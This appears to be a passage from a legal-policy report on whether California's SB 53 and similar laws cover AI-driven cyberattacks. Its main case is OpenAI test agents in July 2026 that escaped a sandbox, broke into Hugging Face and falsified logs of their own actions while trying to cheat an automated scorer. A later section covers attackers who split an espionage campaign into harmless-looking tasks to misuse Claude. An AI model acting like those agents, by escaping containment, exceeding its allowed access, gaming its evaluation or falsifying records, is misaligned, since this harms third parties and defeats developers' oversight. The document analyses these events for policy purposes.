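Companies can also change their promises. A developer that materially alters its SB 53 framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. Anthropic praised the law for ensuring that companies couldn't abandon commitments "quietly", though they can still abandon them if they disclose the change. The 30-day rule doesn't apply to voluntary policies that aren't part of a company's legal framework. Anthropic dropped the cyber category from its voluntary policy in February 2026. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Astra was approaching the framework's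 highest cyber level.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) notes that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had published both the rating and the rule. An outsider is much less likely to find out whether a company's monitoring works as described.

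Older laws may do more than the frontier AI laws to enforce developers' voluntary promises. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Its caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Neither law has a billion-dollar threshold or an autonomy condition, so a company that broke a public promise not to help human hackers could be sued under either, even if SB 53 didn't cover the promise.

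## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: autonomous but below the damage threshold

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, though nobody had told them to attack it. The intrusion led to California's lawsuit and is the best test so far of SB 53's cyberattack wording. It was close to the autonomous cyberattack that SB 53 describes, except that it apparently injured nobody and almost certainly did far less than $1 billion of damage.

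### What the agents did and what they reached

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages despite being meant to run in isolation, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools, which they described as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand long transcripts, so their figures are approximate. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat on the test.

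According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the agents were inside the company's systems for about two and a half days. The company reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, dated 9 to 13 July. The last action came after its security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without naming the attacker. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and announced this on 21 July.

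OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused a customer's account at one outside service and a customer's application at another. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the company's public models or datasets. The company later found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI's statement that the incident did not affect customer data refers to OpenAI's own customers.

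None of these organisations seems to have published an estimate of the loss.

### The definition applied to the intrusion

| Element of SB 53's definition | Facts of the intrusion | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack | The agents entered without permission, ran commands and copied private data | Very probably |
| No meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | Nobody chose the target or directed the attack, and OpenAI noticed nothing until six days after it ended | Very probably |
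| Evading the developer's control (an alternative to the first two) | The agents left an environment built to contain them | Yes |
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | None reported | No |
| More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property (an alternative to casualties) | No published estimate, but almost certainly far less | No |
| A single incident | One main victim and a shared effort over a few days | Probably |

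SB 53 doesn't define "cyberattack", so OpenAI could argue that this was spying rather than a cyberattack. In KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute wrote that if a foreign state had done the same thing, people would probably call it "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage". But most people would also call that a cyberattack, and OpenAI's technical report refers to "the Hugging Face attack". Besides copying data, the agents modified a private code repository, although Hugging Face never put the change into use.

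If the word requires a hostile purpose, the case is harder. The agents were trying to get a better test score, and apparently not to damage Hugging Face. But Wijk and colleagues found agents that joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their assigned task. A person who breaks into an office to steal exam answers is still a burglar, and a court would probably reason the same way here.

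OpenAI's staff had set up the test, switched off some safeguards and asked the models to hack, but, as KQED put it, the models "were not told to leave the building". On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' behaviour, and on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. That was a human decision about the agents, but it came two weeks before the break-in and concerned OpenAI's own network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as ones "that no human directed", so the company would struggle to argue later that its staff had been supervising them.

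Hugging Face's security team intervened by cutting the agents off, but the attack can still meet the autonomy condition. Otherwise, no attack that a victim resisted could meet it.

The damage falls far short of the threshold. If Hugging Face had needed 150 specialists for 90 days at $2,000 a day each, they would have cost $27 million, less than 3% of the threshold. Copying private data may not add much to the damage, because the owner still has the data and it is unclear whether the owner has lost any property. OpenAI also rebuilt part of its research network and delayed some training. The definition doesn't seem to exclude damage to a developer's own property, but a delay in training a model isn't property damage in the ordinary sense.

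The single-incident rule is easier to apply here than to a campaign against many companies, because the agents shared information and had one main target. The incident's boundary is still debatable, since OpenAI treats the agents' attack on its own research network as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, although some of the same agents took part in both. The losses are small enough to fall below the damage threshold whether the two are counted together or separately.

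### The risk that the intrusion revealed

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by what is foreseeable, so the intrusion can be strong evidence of such a risk without being a disaster. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one part of a server to administrative control across several groups of servers. They used that control to look for clues about a test. Agents with another goal might have altered software that Hugging Face's users download. If 2,000 companies had installed the altered version and lost $600,000 each, the damage would have been $1.2 billion, though a developer could still dispute whether that was one incident.

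Any developer of similar models would now find it hard to call such an attack unforeseeable. OpenAI called the intrusion a "warning shot" and predicted that many other companies' models, including openly available ones, would soon be as capable. Its main reassurance is that the agents ran without the safeguards it applies to its products, which it believes would have detected the attack. That is relevant to the risk from released models, but SB 53 also covers a company's internal use of its models, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage.

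Whether OpenAI should have foreseen the risk before July is more disputed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Agents had gained forbidden internet access by 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this at about the time. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. It fixed the known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that this kind of behaviour had been a focus of their work there.

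These signs made another escape foreseeable, but they were weaker evidence that an escape would cause a billion dollars of damage, which is the test under SB 53. After 13 July, the difference in strength between the evidence for these two risks was much smaller. OpenAI's regular summaries to the state on internal use should reflect this change, and they could inform the state of it even if the intrusion itself was not reportable.

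### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident clearly don't apply. Loss of control and theft of a model's weights count only if someone is killed or injured, and there is no sign that anyone was. The harm was too small to count as a catastrophic risk that had materialised. The bill's July 2025 text also covered loss of control that caused financial damage, so under that version OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the intrusion.

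The fourth kind, deception, is a closer question. The model must deceive its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to deception, and only in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's test measured hacking skill and was not designed to find out whether the agents would mislead OpenAI. KQED's report that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running therefore seems too broad.

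KQED's report also came out before the best evidence of deception. In August, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. The researchers found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. This looks like deceiving the developer, since OpenAI uses those records to learn what its agents did.

OpenAI could point out that the falsification was small in scale, that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which is arguably different from evading safety monitoring, and that the falsified records weren't what made the intrusion dangerous. A court could avoid the last objection by treating the agents' escape as deception too, on the theory that they fooled the computers meant to contain them. But then almost any hack of a developer's own systems would count as deception, and the injury requirement for loss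 of control would have little effect. The argument that OpenAI had to report is respectable but far from certain to succeed.

If OpenAI knew enough on 20 July to start the 15-day period, its deadline was 4 August. The deadline was later if OpenAI learned about the falsified records only during the subsequent investigation.

There seems to be no public record that OpenAI reported the intrusion to California's Office of Emergency Services. According to KQED, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED doesn't name those authorities. If OpenAI did file a report because the law required it, the incident could only have qualified under the law's deception category.

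### California's lawsuit

State attorneys general used older powers to investigate. Alabama's issued a subpoena in August, after joining other states in a letter to OpenAI demanding transparency, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the intrusion and served a subpoena on 30 September. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) that it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law.

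On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

The suit makes two legal claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. The second is public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a community or a substantial number of people share. The Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) summarises that claim as an allegation that the company's conduct could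 put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk.

The complaint's caption cites those two laws, and neither Xinhua nor the Associated Press mentions a claim under SB 53. California courts have long allowed plaintiffs to base claims under the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law on violations of other statutes, so the state might still argue that a breach of SB 53 was an unlawful business practice. It would then have to prove the breach, either through the uncertain deception argument or by showing that OpenAI had failed to follow its own framework. The fraud and nuisance claims don't require proof that OpenAI breached SB 53.

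According to Xinhua, the state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, surrender of any resulting profits, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. SB 53's maximum is much higher, at $1 million per violation, but the state could try to prove many violations. If it proved 200 against each of the two defendants, the penalties would also total $1 million. The court orders could matter more than the money, because a judge could tell OpenAI to change how it tests models, while SB 53 mostly requires disclosure.

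*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's argument that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also accuses the company of answering its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information". OpenAI allegedly told investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

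OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its new system for identifying when agents depart from instructions. He said OpenAI would keep working constructively with the attorney general's office.

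He has a point about the industry, since Anthropic has also disclosed failures to contain its models. But that is a weak answer to the deception claim, which is about whether OpenAI told the public that its safeguards were better than they were. The nuisance claim looks harder for the state, because the known victims are a few companies and their customers, and much of the alleged danger to the wider public is in the future.

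### Should developers have to report near misses?

SB 53 could make an intrusion like this reportable by keeping its definition of catastrophe and requiring reports of less serious incidents. This would be better than lowering the $1 billion threshold, which the legislature might have to cut to a few million dollars. Developers would then have to plan for many ordinary crimes as catastrophes. The loss-of-control category already has a much lower severity threshold, a single injury, so legislators would only have to remove the injury requirement there. The federal FRONTIER Act would do this.

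The timeline is the best argument for a lower trigger. Agents gained forbidden internet access on 26 May, and people at OpenAI noticed some of it around then. If the law had required OpenAI to report any loss of control within 15 days, the state might have learned of the problem by about 10 June, a month before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Even if the state had done nothing with the report, preparing it would have forced somebody to decide how serious the problem was. OpenAI admits that the leaders who handled the early July incident didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages. But the duty would have worked only if the staff who first saw the behaviour had recognised it as a loss of control, and they might not have.

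A lower trigger would also help the state learn how common these events are. KQED wrote in July that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could tell how often models had escaped at companies that kept quiet. The 80 incidents alleged in the complaint suggest that the number at one company was much higher than the public knew, and California apparently needed an investigation to find out.

Voluntary disclosure has other limits. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues see more than a thousand transcripts, but it set the scope of their inquiry and could remove non-public information from their report. They acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. METR has since called for investigators to have much more access, including to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview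 staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted the law to require such access above a set severity, as with the federal board that investigates plane crashes. If legislators used SB 53's billion-dollar figure as that threshold, the law wouldn't require such access for the Hugging Face intrusion.

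The volume of reports is a reasonable objection to a lower reporting trigger, but mostly to a badly written one. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests alone, and it describes cheating as a common problem in training. If every attempt to get around a restriction were reportable, the Office of Emergency Services would receive far more reports than it could read. But it could manage 80 reports from one of the largest developers.

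Keeping companies candid is a harder problem. California's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosures about agents that disabled monitoring. A company that expects its reports to be used as evidence against it may search less thoroughly for incidents or describe them as vaguely as it can. Pilots can report near misses to NASA in confidence, with some protection from penalties, which reduces this problem in aviation. A similar rule for AI would make it harder to punish a company like OpenAI for what it reported, and legislators would have to decide whether the information justified that.

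Loss of control is also hard to define when researchers ask a model to escape. KQED described a test in April in which a researcher dared an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from isolation and get in touch. The model did so, then went beyond the request by finding a way to reach the wider internet. That additional step might warrant a report, even though the requested escape was a successful test.

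Senator Wiener told KQED that he still considers SB 53 strong, but that his work isn't finished because AI keeps changing. A revision could require a report whenever a model enters someone else's computer systems without permission, regardless of the damage. That rule would cover the Hugging Face intrusion but exclude most cheating inside a company's own test environment. It would also have covered some events in May, when OpenAI's agents used other people's Hugging Face credentials, but not the takeover of OpenAI's internal service in early July, which involved no outsider's systems.

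## Attacks directed by humans: which past losses would each definition count?

The Hugging Face intrusion met SB 53's autonomy condition but did too little damage to count. The costliest known cyberattacks caused billions of dollars in losses but failed that condition because people directed them. They include NotPetya (2017), the attacks on Change Healthcare (2024) and Jaguar Land Rover (2025), and the Binance theft of October 2026. The 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack caused much smaller measured losses, but it stopped a major fuel supply.

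Nobody has reported that an AI model played an important part in the four attacks before Binance, so testing them against the definitions requires an assumption. Suppose that a frontier model gave the attackers a plan and code tailored to the victim, that no public source offered the same help, and that this help made a real difference. Suppose also that people still chose the victim and made the decisions.

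### What the attacks cost

On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya through a tampered update to Ukrainian tax software. It looked like ransomware but destroyed data permanently. Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021), in *NotPetya*, cite a White House assessment that put total damage at $10 billion, without breaking the figure down.

*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) uses company filings and news reports instead. Eight large listed companies reported about $1.8 billion in costs, and the paper estimates that their customers lost another $7.3 billion in profits. The sum is close to the White House figure, but that may be a coincidence, since the paper leaves out Ukrainian and Russian firms, government agencies and hospitals.

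In May 2021, criminals encrypted business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest pipeline system for refined oil products in the United States. The company shut the pipeline for several days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, some of which the Justice Department recovered. Its chief executive expected repairs to cost tens of millions of dollars. There seems to be no authoritative estimate of what the fuel shortages cost everyone else.

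Change Healthcare processes medical claims for much of the United States. Its parent, UnitedHealth Group, estimated that the February 2024 ransomware attack on Change cost about $3.1 billion that year, with roughly $2.2 billion for the response and $0.9 billion from disrupted business. These figures come from UnitedHealth's own accounts and exclude what clinics and pharmacies lost while they waited for payment.

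The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit, estimated that the Jaguar Land Rover attack cost the UK economy as a whole £1.9 billion, or about $2.5 billion (Hallam 2025, *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*). Computer Weekly reported that the attack harmed more than 5,000 other organisations (*Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*). The centre counted lost business, incident response, rebuilding computer systems and disruption to suppliers (Infosecurity Magazine, *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*). BusinessCloud gives a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, depending on how fast the carmaker recovered, and notes that most of the loss was in manufacturing output.

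The Binance figure is simpler because the thieves took money. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that they stole $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency, of which Binance and other platforms froze about $2.85 billion. That leaves a net loss of about $3.5 billion. A day earlier, *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) had put the net loss at roughly $3.8 billion because less had been frozen by then. The FBI blames a North Korean state group, and North Korea denies it.

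### The AI tool in the Binance theft

The attackers who stole from Binance used one of the company's own AI tools. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In June an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool, which gave the attackers information about his colleagues. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and had him download a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used his computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they ran a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers.

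Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that only the use of the victim's AI was new. He said of the other steps that "none of it required a model". Roberts found no evidence that AI agents carried out the attack, but thought its speed and the spread of the money across thousands of wallets suggested that the thieves had used AI to improve their methods. This is a guess, since ordinary scripts can also move money quickly.

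On the known facts, SB 53 wouldn't count the theft. The accounts don't identify the model behind the tool, and people directed the operation. Intruders took control of the tool from Binance and it apparently did what they wanted, so it didn't "evade" its user's control in the statute's sense. The comparison below therefore makes the same assumption for Binance as for the other attacks.

### The five attacks under four definitions

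| Attack | SB 1047 as passed | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | Arguable: target | Probably not: autonomy | No: autonomy | Probably yes |
| Colonial Pipeline | No: target, and probably dollars | No: dollars, and probably autonomy | No: autonomy and dollars | No on known losses: dollars |
| Change Healthcare | Yes | Probably not: autonomy | No: autonomy | Uncertain: kind of help, and dollars |
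| Jaguar Land Rover | No: target | Probably not: autonomy | No: autonomy, and probably dollars | Probably not: dollars |
| Binance | Doubtful: target | Probably not: autonomy | No: autonomy | Probably yes, if the model wrote the malware |

SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws that copy its definition count none of the five attacks. The autonomy condition alone excludes each one, however much damage it caused.

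SB 53 wouldn't count NotPetya, even though the program spread from computer to computer without human help after its release, because the law requires a frontier model to engage in the conduct and NotPetya was ordinary code. If a model had written the program for Russian officers, it would still only have helped them with an attack, even though the program then spread on its own. The answer would be different if a frontier model had travelled with the program and selected which systems to destroy without human direction.

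New York's June 2025 text is a little less certain, because a court might read "aiding and abetting" to include a model advising a human. The rule on intervening human actors would still be an obstacle. NotPetya would count only if an attack by a foreign military were shown to be a "probable consequence" of releasing the model. Binance is more likely to count. The company had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts in 2026 alone, so a developer could hardly call such a theft unforeseeable, and the loss was clearly monetary.

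Whether SB 1047 would have counted an attack usually depends on the target. The bill covered attacks on critical infrastructure, but it would not have counted the best-known American example, the attack on Colonial Pipeline. The pipeline runs from Texas to New Jersey, and its failure would have had little effect on security or health in California. The bill would have counted the attack on Change Healthcare, because hospitals and pharmacies in California depended on the company to get paid.

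Whether SB 1047 would have counted the losses from NotPetya is less clear. The attack paralysed 17 of the 76 ports run by the shipping company Maersk, including its terminal in Los Angeles. SB 1047 didn't require the damage to occur in California, but it did require an attack on infrastructure important to the state. A developer would argue that only the losses from the Los Angeles terminal counted. The state would answer that this was a single attack on one connected shipping network, so all the losses counted.

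Senator Wiener gave the banking system as an example of critical infrastructure, and a large exchange like Binance resembles a bank in some ways. But California's economy could probably function without Binance.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the answer depends largely on whether the model helped to develop or release a "cyber weapon". NotPetya is about as clear an example of such a weapon as exists. When the US and British governments blamed Russia for it, the British Foreign Office spoke of "a new era of warfare" (Meyer, 2018, *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’*).

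The bill counts only help "that is not publicly available", and NotPetya also shows how that limit might work. The attackers combined EternalBlue, a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency and leaked two months earlier, with Mimikatz, which a French programmer had put online. A model would have added to what was public by combining the two into a program able to spread through a company's whole network, but not by merely supplying either tool.

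The attackers at Change Healthcare used stolen login details to get in through a remote-access service that didn't require a second form of identification. Writing the ransomware they installed afterwards would be help with a weapon, but advice on using the stolen details isn't obviously so. At Binance, the malware in the coding test and the script used on the wallet service look like weapons in the ordinary technical sense.

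The counting rule doesn't change the result for any of the five attacks. NotPetya was released once. The Binance thieves first transferred almost $400 million, then $1.4 billion in bitcoin, and then made about 50 more transactions. Even if a court treated these stages as separate incidents, the bitcoin alone exceeded $1 billion.

The single-incident rule matters more for smaller thefts. Greig notes that alleged North Korean groups took $290 million from the Drift crypto platform earlier in 2026. Four thefts of that size would total $1.16 billion, but under the rule they would count only if a court treated them as one incident.

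### What counts as damage

The published totals measure economic loss, but not all the definitions use that measure. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count "damage to, or loss of, property", which covers wiped data and ruined computers but may not cover losses from a week without orders.

Only two of the eight companies' figures for NotPetya separate repairs from lost sales. The food company Mondelez spent $84 million of its $180 million on investigating the attack and restoring its networks, and the software company Nuance spent $24 million of its $92 million on restoration. Together, these costs were about 40% of the two companies' combined total. If the same share held for all eight companies, their repairs cost about $720 million, which is below the threshold. If it held for the White House's $10 billion total, repairs cost $4 billion, which is above it. Both estimates rely on data from only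 two companies, but they show that whether NotPetya meets the threshold can depend on which total is used.

The Jaguar Land Rover attack probably caused well under $1 billion in property damage. More than half of the $2.5 billion in losses was lost output, and the rest, less than $1.25 billion, includes suppliers' lost business. Property damage at Change Healthcare would reach $1 billion only if nearly half of the $2.2 billion spent on the response went to repairing systems and data. UnitedHealth's headline figures don't show whether it did.

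The wording of New York's June text, "damages to rights in money or property", could cover more losses. A manufacturer waiting for a Maersk container had a contractual right to its delivery, and a late delivery arguably damaged that right. On this reading, the definition might count some of the $7.3 billion that customers lost after NotPetya. The case for counting those losses under SB 53 looks weaker, because the customers' own property was often untouched. California courts are generally reluctant to let businesses recover purely financial losses in negligence cases, and a court might be similarly cautious here, although a definition of catastrophe has a different purpose from a rule on compensation.

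Some sales that seem lost are only delayed. The skincare company Beiersdorf reported that NotPetya had shifted €35 million of sales from one quarter to the next. Those sales would count as losses in an estimate made in the first month, but not in one made at the end of the year. A developer deciding whether to report an incident has to use the early estimate.

Recovery costs are the easiest losses to defend as property damage, but repairs need to be separated from improvements. Maersk repaired its network by reinstalling 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. It then approved nearly every security feature its staff asked for, including a company-wide move to Windows 10. Those improvements left Maersk better protected than before the attack, so their cost isn't a good measure of what the attack destroyed. Company accounts often don't separate the two. Steinberg and colleagues also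 report that some Maersk staff thought the company's own estimate of $250 million to $300 million was too low.

Ransoms are money lost to extortion, so they should count, but they rarely make a difference. UnitedHealth paid $22 million, less than 1% of its reported cost. Whether to count stolen money that is later frozen matters more. That choice affects $2.85 billion at Binance, though the theft passes the threshold either way. The company's promise to cover its customers' losses shifts those losses to the company without reducing the total.

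A fall in a company's share price doesn't count under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), excludes it in its definition of "property". The exclusion is sensible because a fall in market value can be much larger than the costs a company reports. Crosignani and colleagues found that shares in the companies NotPetya hit directly fell by about 5% after the companies disclosed the damage. For a company worth $50 billion, that would be $2.5 billion, several times what any of them reported in actual costs.

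Harm outside the state can generally still count. SB 53 doesn't require the damage to happen in California, so a loss in Solihull counts as much as one in San Diego. New York's June text applied to models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in New York, a condition on the model's location rather than the victim's. Only SB 1047's infrastructure test depended on effects within the state.

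Deaths from disrupted hospital care are the hardest harm to count. The cause is usually indirect, such as a longer ambulance journey or a late test result, so nobody can be sure that the patient would otherwise have lived. Researchers can estimate such deaths only by comparing groups of patients. In a 2023 paper, the health researchers Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks on US hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

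That is about the number of deaths SB 53 requires from a single incident, but it is the total from six years of separate attacks, though the estimate leaves out everyone not on Medicare. An attack on one hospital would very probably cause too few deaths to count, but an attack on a supplier that many hospitals share might reach the threshold. If it disrupted 200 hospitals and led to one additional death at every third hospital, about 67 people would die. A developer can include that scenario in a risk assessment without identifying any victims. Proving afterwards that more than 50 particular deaths "arose from" the attack would be much harder, and nobody seems to have published a death count for the Change Healthcare attack.

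### Where "no meaningful human oversight" begins

Humans plainly directed all five attacks. A closer test of the autonomy condition is a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025, about two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used the company's Claude Code tool against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It reported no deaths and no dollar loss, so the campaign would not meet the severity threshold in any of the four texts. The autonomy condition would matter if a similar campaign caused a billion dollars of damage.

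According to Anthropic, Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it took. The operators chose the targets, approved the move from scanning to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen credentials and made the final decision on what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The human share of the working time in these examples was between about 1% and 14%.

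The legal question, though, depends more on whether a person could have stopped or redirected the attack at key points, and knew enough to do so, than on how much of the work they did. A manager can do 5% of the work on a project and still supervise it. These operators could have stopped or redirected the attack, since no break-in went ahead unless they approved it. They also had good reason to check Claude's work carefully, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work.

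SB 53 therefore probably wouldn't treat this campaign as autonomous. Anthropic describes the operation as one "with human supervision", although it also refers to "minimal human oversight" in the same report. SB 1047's crime provision and the early drafts of the RAISE Act would have fitted the campaign much better because they allowed limited human involvement.

Small changes to the facts could give a different answer. If the operators had typed in 30 names and come back a week later, choosing the victims would probably not have counted as supervising the attack. If they had clicked "approve" within seconds every time without reading anything, they would have had oversight in form, but it would be hard to call it meaningful. A harder case is an operator who sees nothing until the model asks at the end which stolen files to keep. That person supervised the theft but arguably not the break-ins.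 The result might depend on whether a court looks at the whole campaign or only at the conduct that caused the damage.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* described cybersecurity critics as sceptical of Anthropic's report. Critics often complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses or code samples, that other defenders use to check such a claim. Dan Tentler, a security researcher, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get these models to do things nobody else could. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement, which had at first claimed thousands of requests per second.

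The 80% to 90% figure also deserves some caution. The report bases it on request volumes, tempo and patterns of activity but gives no calculation. It treats a sustained rate of several operations per second as proof that the model was working autonomously. Ordinary scanning software works at that speed too, so the rate proves automation but is weak evidence of who was making the judgments. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, since the report recommends AI for cyber defence. On the other hand, the report discloses facts that make the campaign less impressive, such as the low success rate, the reliance on freely available hacking tools and the invented results.

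The dispute makes little difference under SB 53, because the campaign did not meet the law's autonomy condition even by Anthropic's account. If the critics are right, people did more of the work than Anthropic believed, and the campaign was even further from meeting that condition.

The operators checked Claude's results partly because they couldn't trust them. They would have less reason to check a model that made fewer mistakes, and with fewer checks the same campaign might fall within SB 53. It is odd for a developer's legal duties to depend on how closely attackers supervise the model. Keeping one careful approver takes an attack outside the definition, even if the model does the same work it would do without one.

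### The argument over excluding hacking assistance

The best reason to leave hacking assistance out of a definition is that defenders need the same help. Anthropic says that the abilities the attackers used also make its model Claude valuable for defence, and that its investigators relied on Claude heavily to analyse the campaign. If developers refused such help to everyone, defenders could lose more than attackers, who can turn to other models or existing tools.

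Hacking assistance is also hard to police. The operators told Claude they were doing defensive tests for legitimate security firms. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless, and a model that sees only one such task has little evidence that it is part of an attack.

Even after an attack, a developer may not know that its model was involved. Roberts and Segal examined the same theft but disagreed about how much AI had helped the thieves. If a criminal used a downloaded copy of a model, the developer would have no records of that use, so it could not obey a duty to report every disaster the model had materially assisted.

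There is also an argument from principle that a law aimed at developers is needed more when a model acts alone. Criminal law already applies to a person who directs an attack, but it may have no one to punish when no person did. This argument is weakest for the largest losses, because prosecutors are unlikely to catch the Russian officers behind NotPetya, or the hackers who robbed Binance if the FBI is right that they were North Korean.

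The main argument against excluding attacks directed by humans is the size of past losses. NotPetya, Binance, Change Healthcare and Jaguar Land Rover each cost more than $2 billion. No known attack by a model acting alone has come near that, so excluding all four from a law about catastrophic cyberattacks needs a good explanation.

Those attackers had little help from AI, so their success shows that human-directed attacks can be catastrophic, but not that models will make them more common or more severe. The espionage campaign provides some evidence of what models add. A few operators, spending minutes at a time, targeted about 30 organisations using tools that anyone could download. Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out large attacks of this kind. The comparison with autonomous attacks is also a little unfair, because models that can run an attack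 alone are so new that they have had little time to cause a disaster.

The worry about defenders is weaker against a disclosure law like SB 53 than against a ban. A security engineer loses nothing when a company has to publish how much its model could help a criminal. She might lose some access if the company then promised strict safeguards and had to keep that promise, but the company would choose the safeguards itself and could give verified defenders wider access.

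Policing this misuse is difficult but possible. The operators deceived Claude one task at a time, but the sustained pattern of their activity eventually led to their detection. Anthropic banned their accounts and notified many of the organisations affected. A company that hosts its own model can look for such patterns across many conversations, and a framework could describe this safeguard.

The difficulty of finding out who used a model, and for what, is a fair reason to limit incident reporting but a poor one for leaving hacking assistance out of risk assessments, because a developer can test how much its model helps a skilled attacker without knowing who will use it. Legislators could include expert-level help in the definition that governs frameworks and assessments, and require an incident report only when the developer learns that its model materially helped cause the damage. Anthropic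 could have met that duty for the 2025 campaign, which it discovered through its own monitoring. The developer of a model that someone downloaded and ran privately usually wouldn't learn of the misuse, so it wouldn't have to report it.
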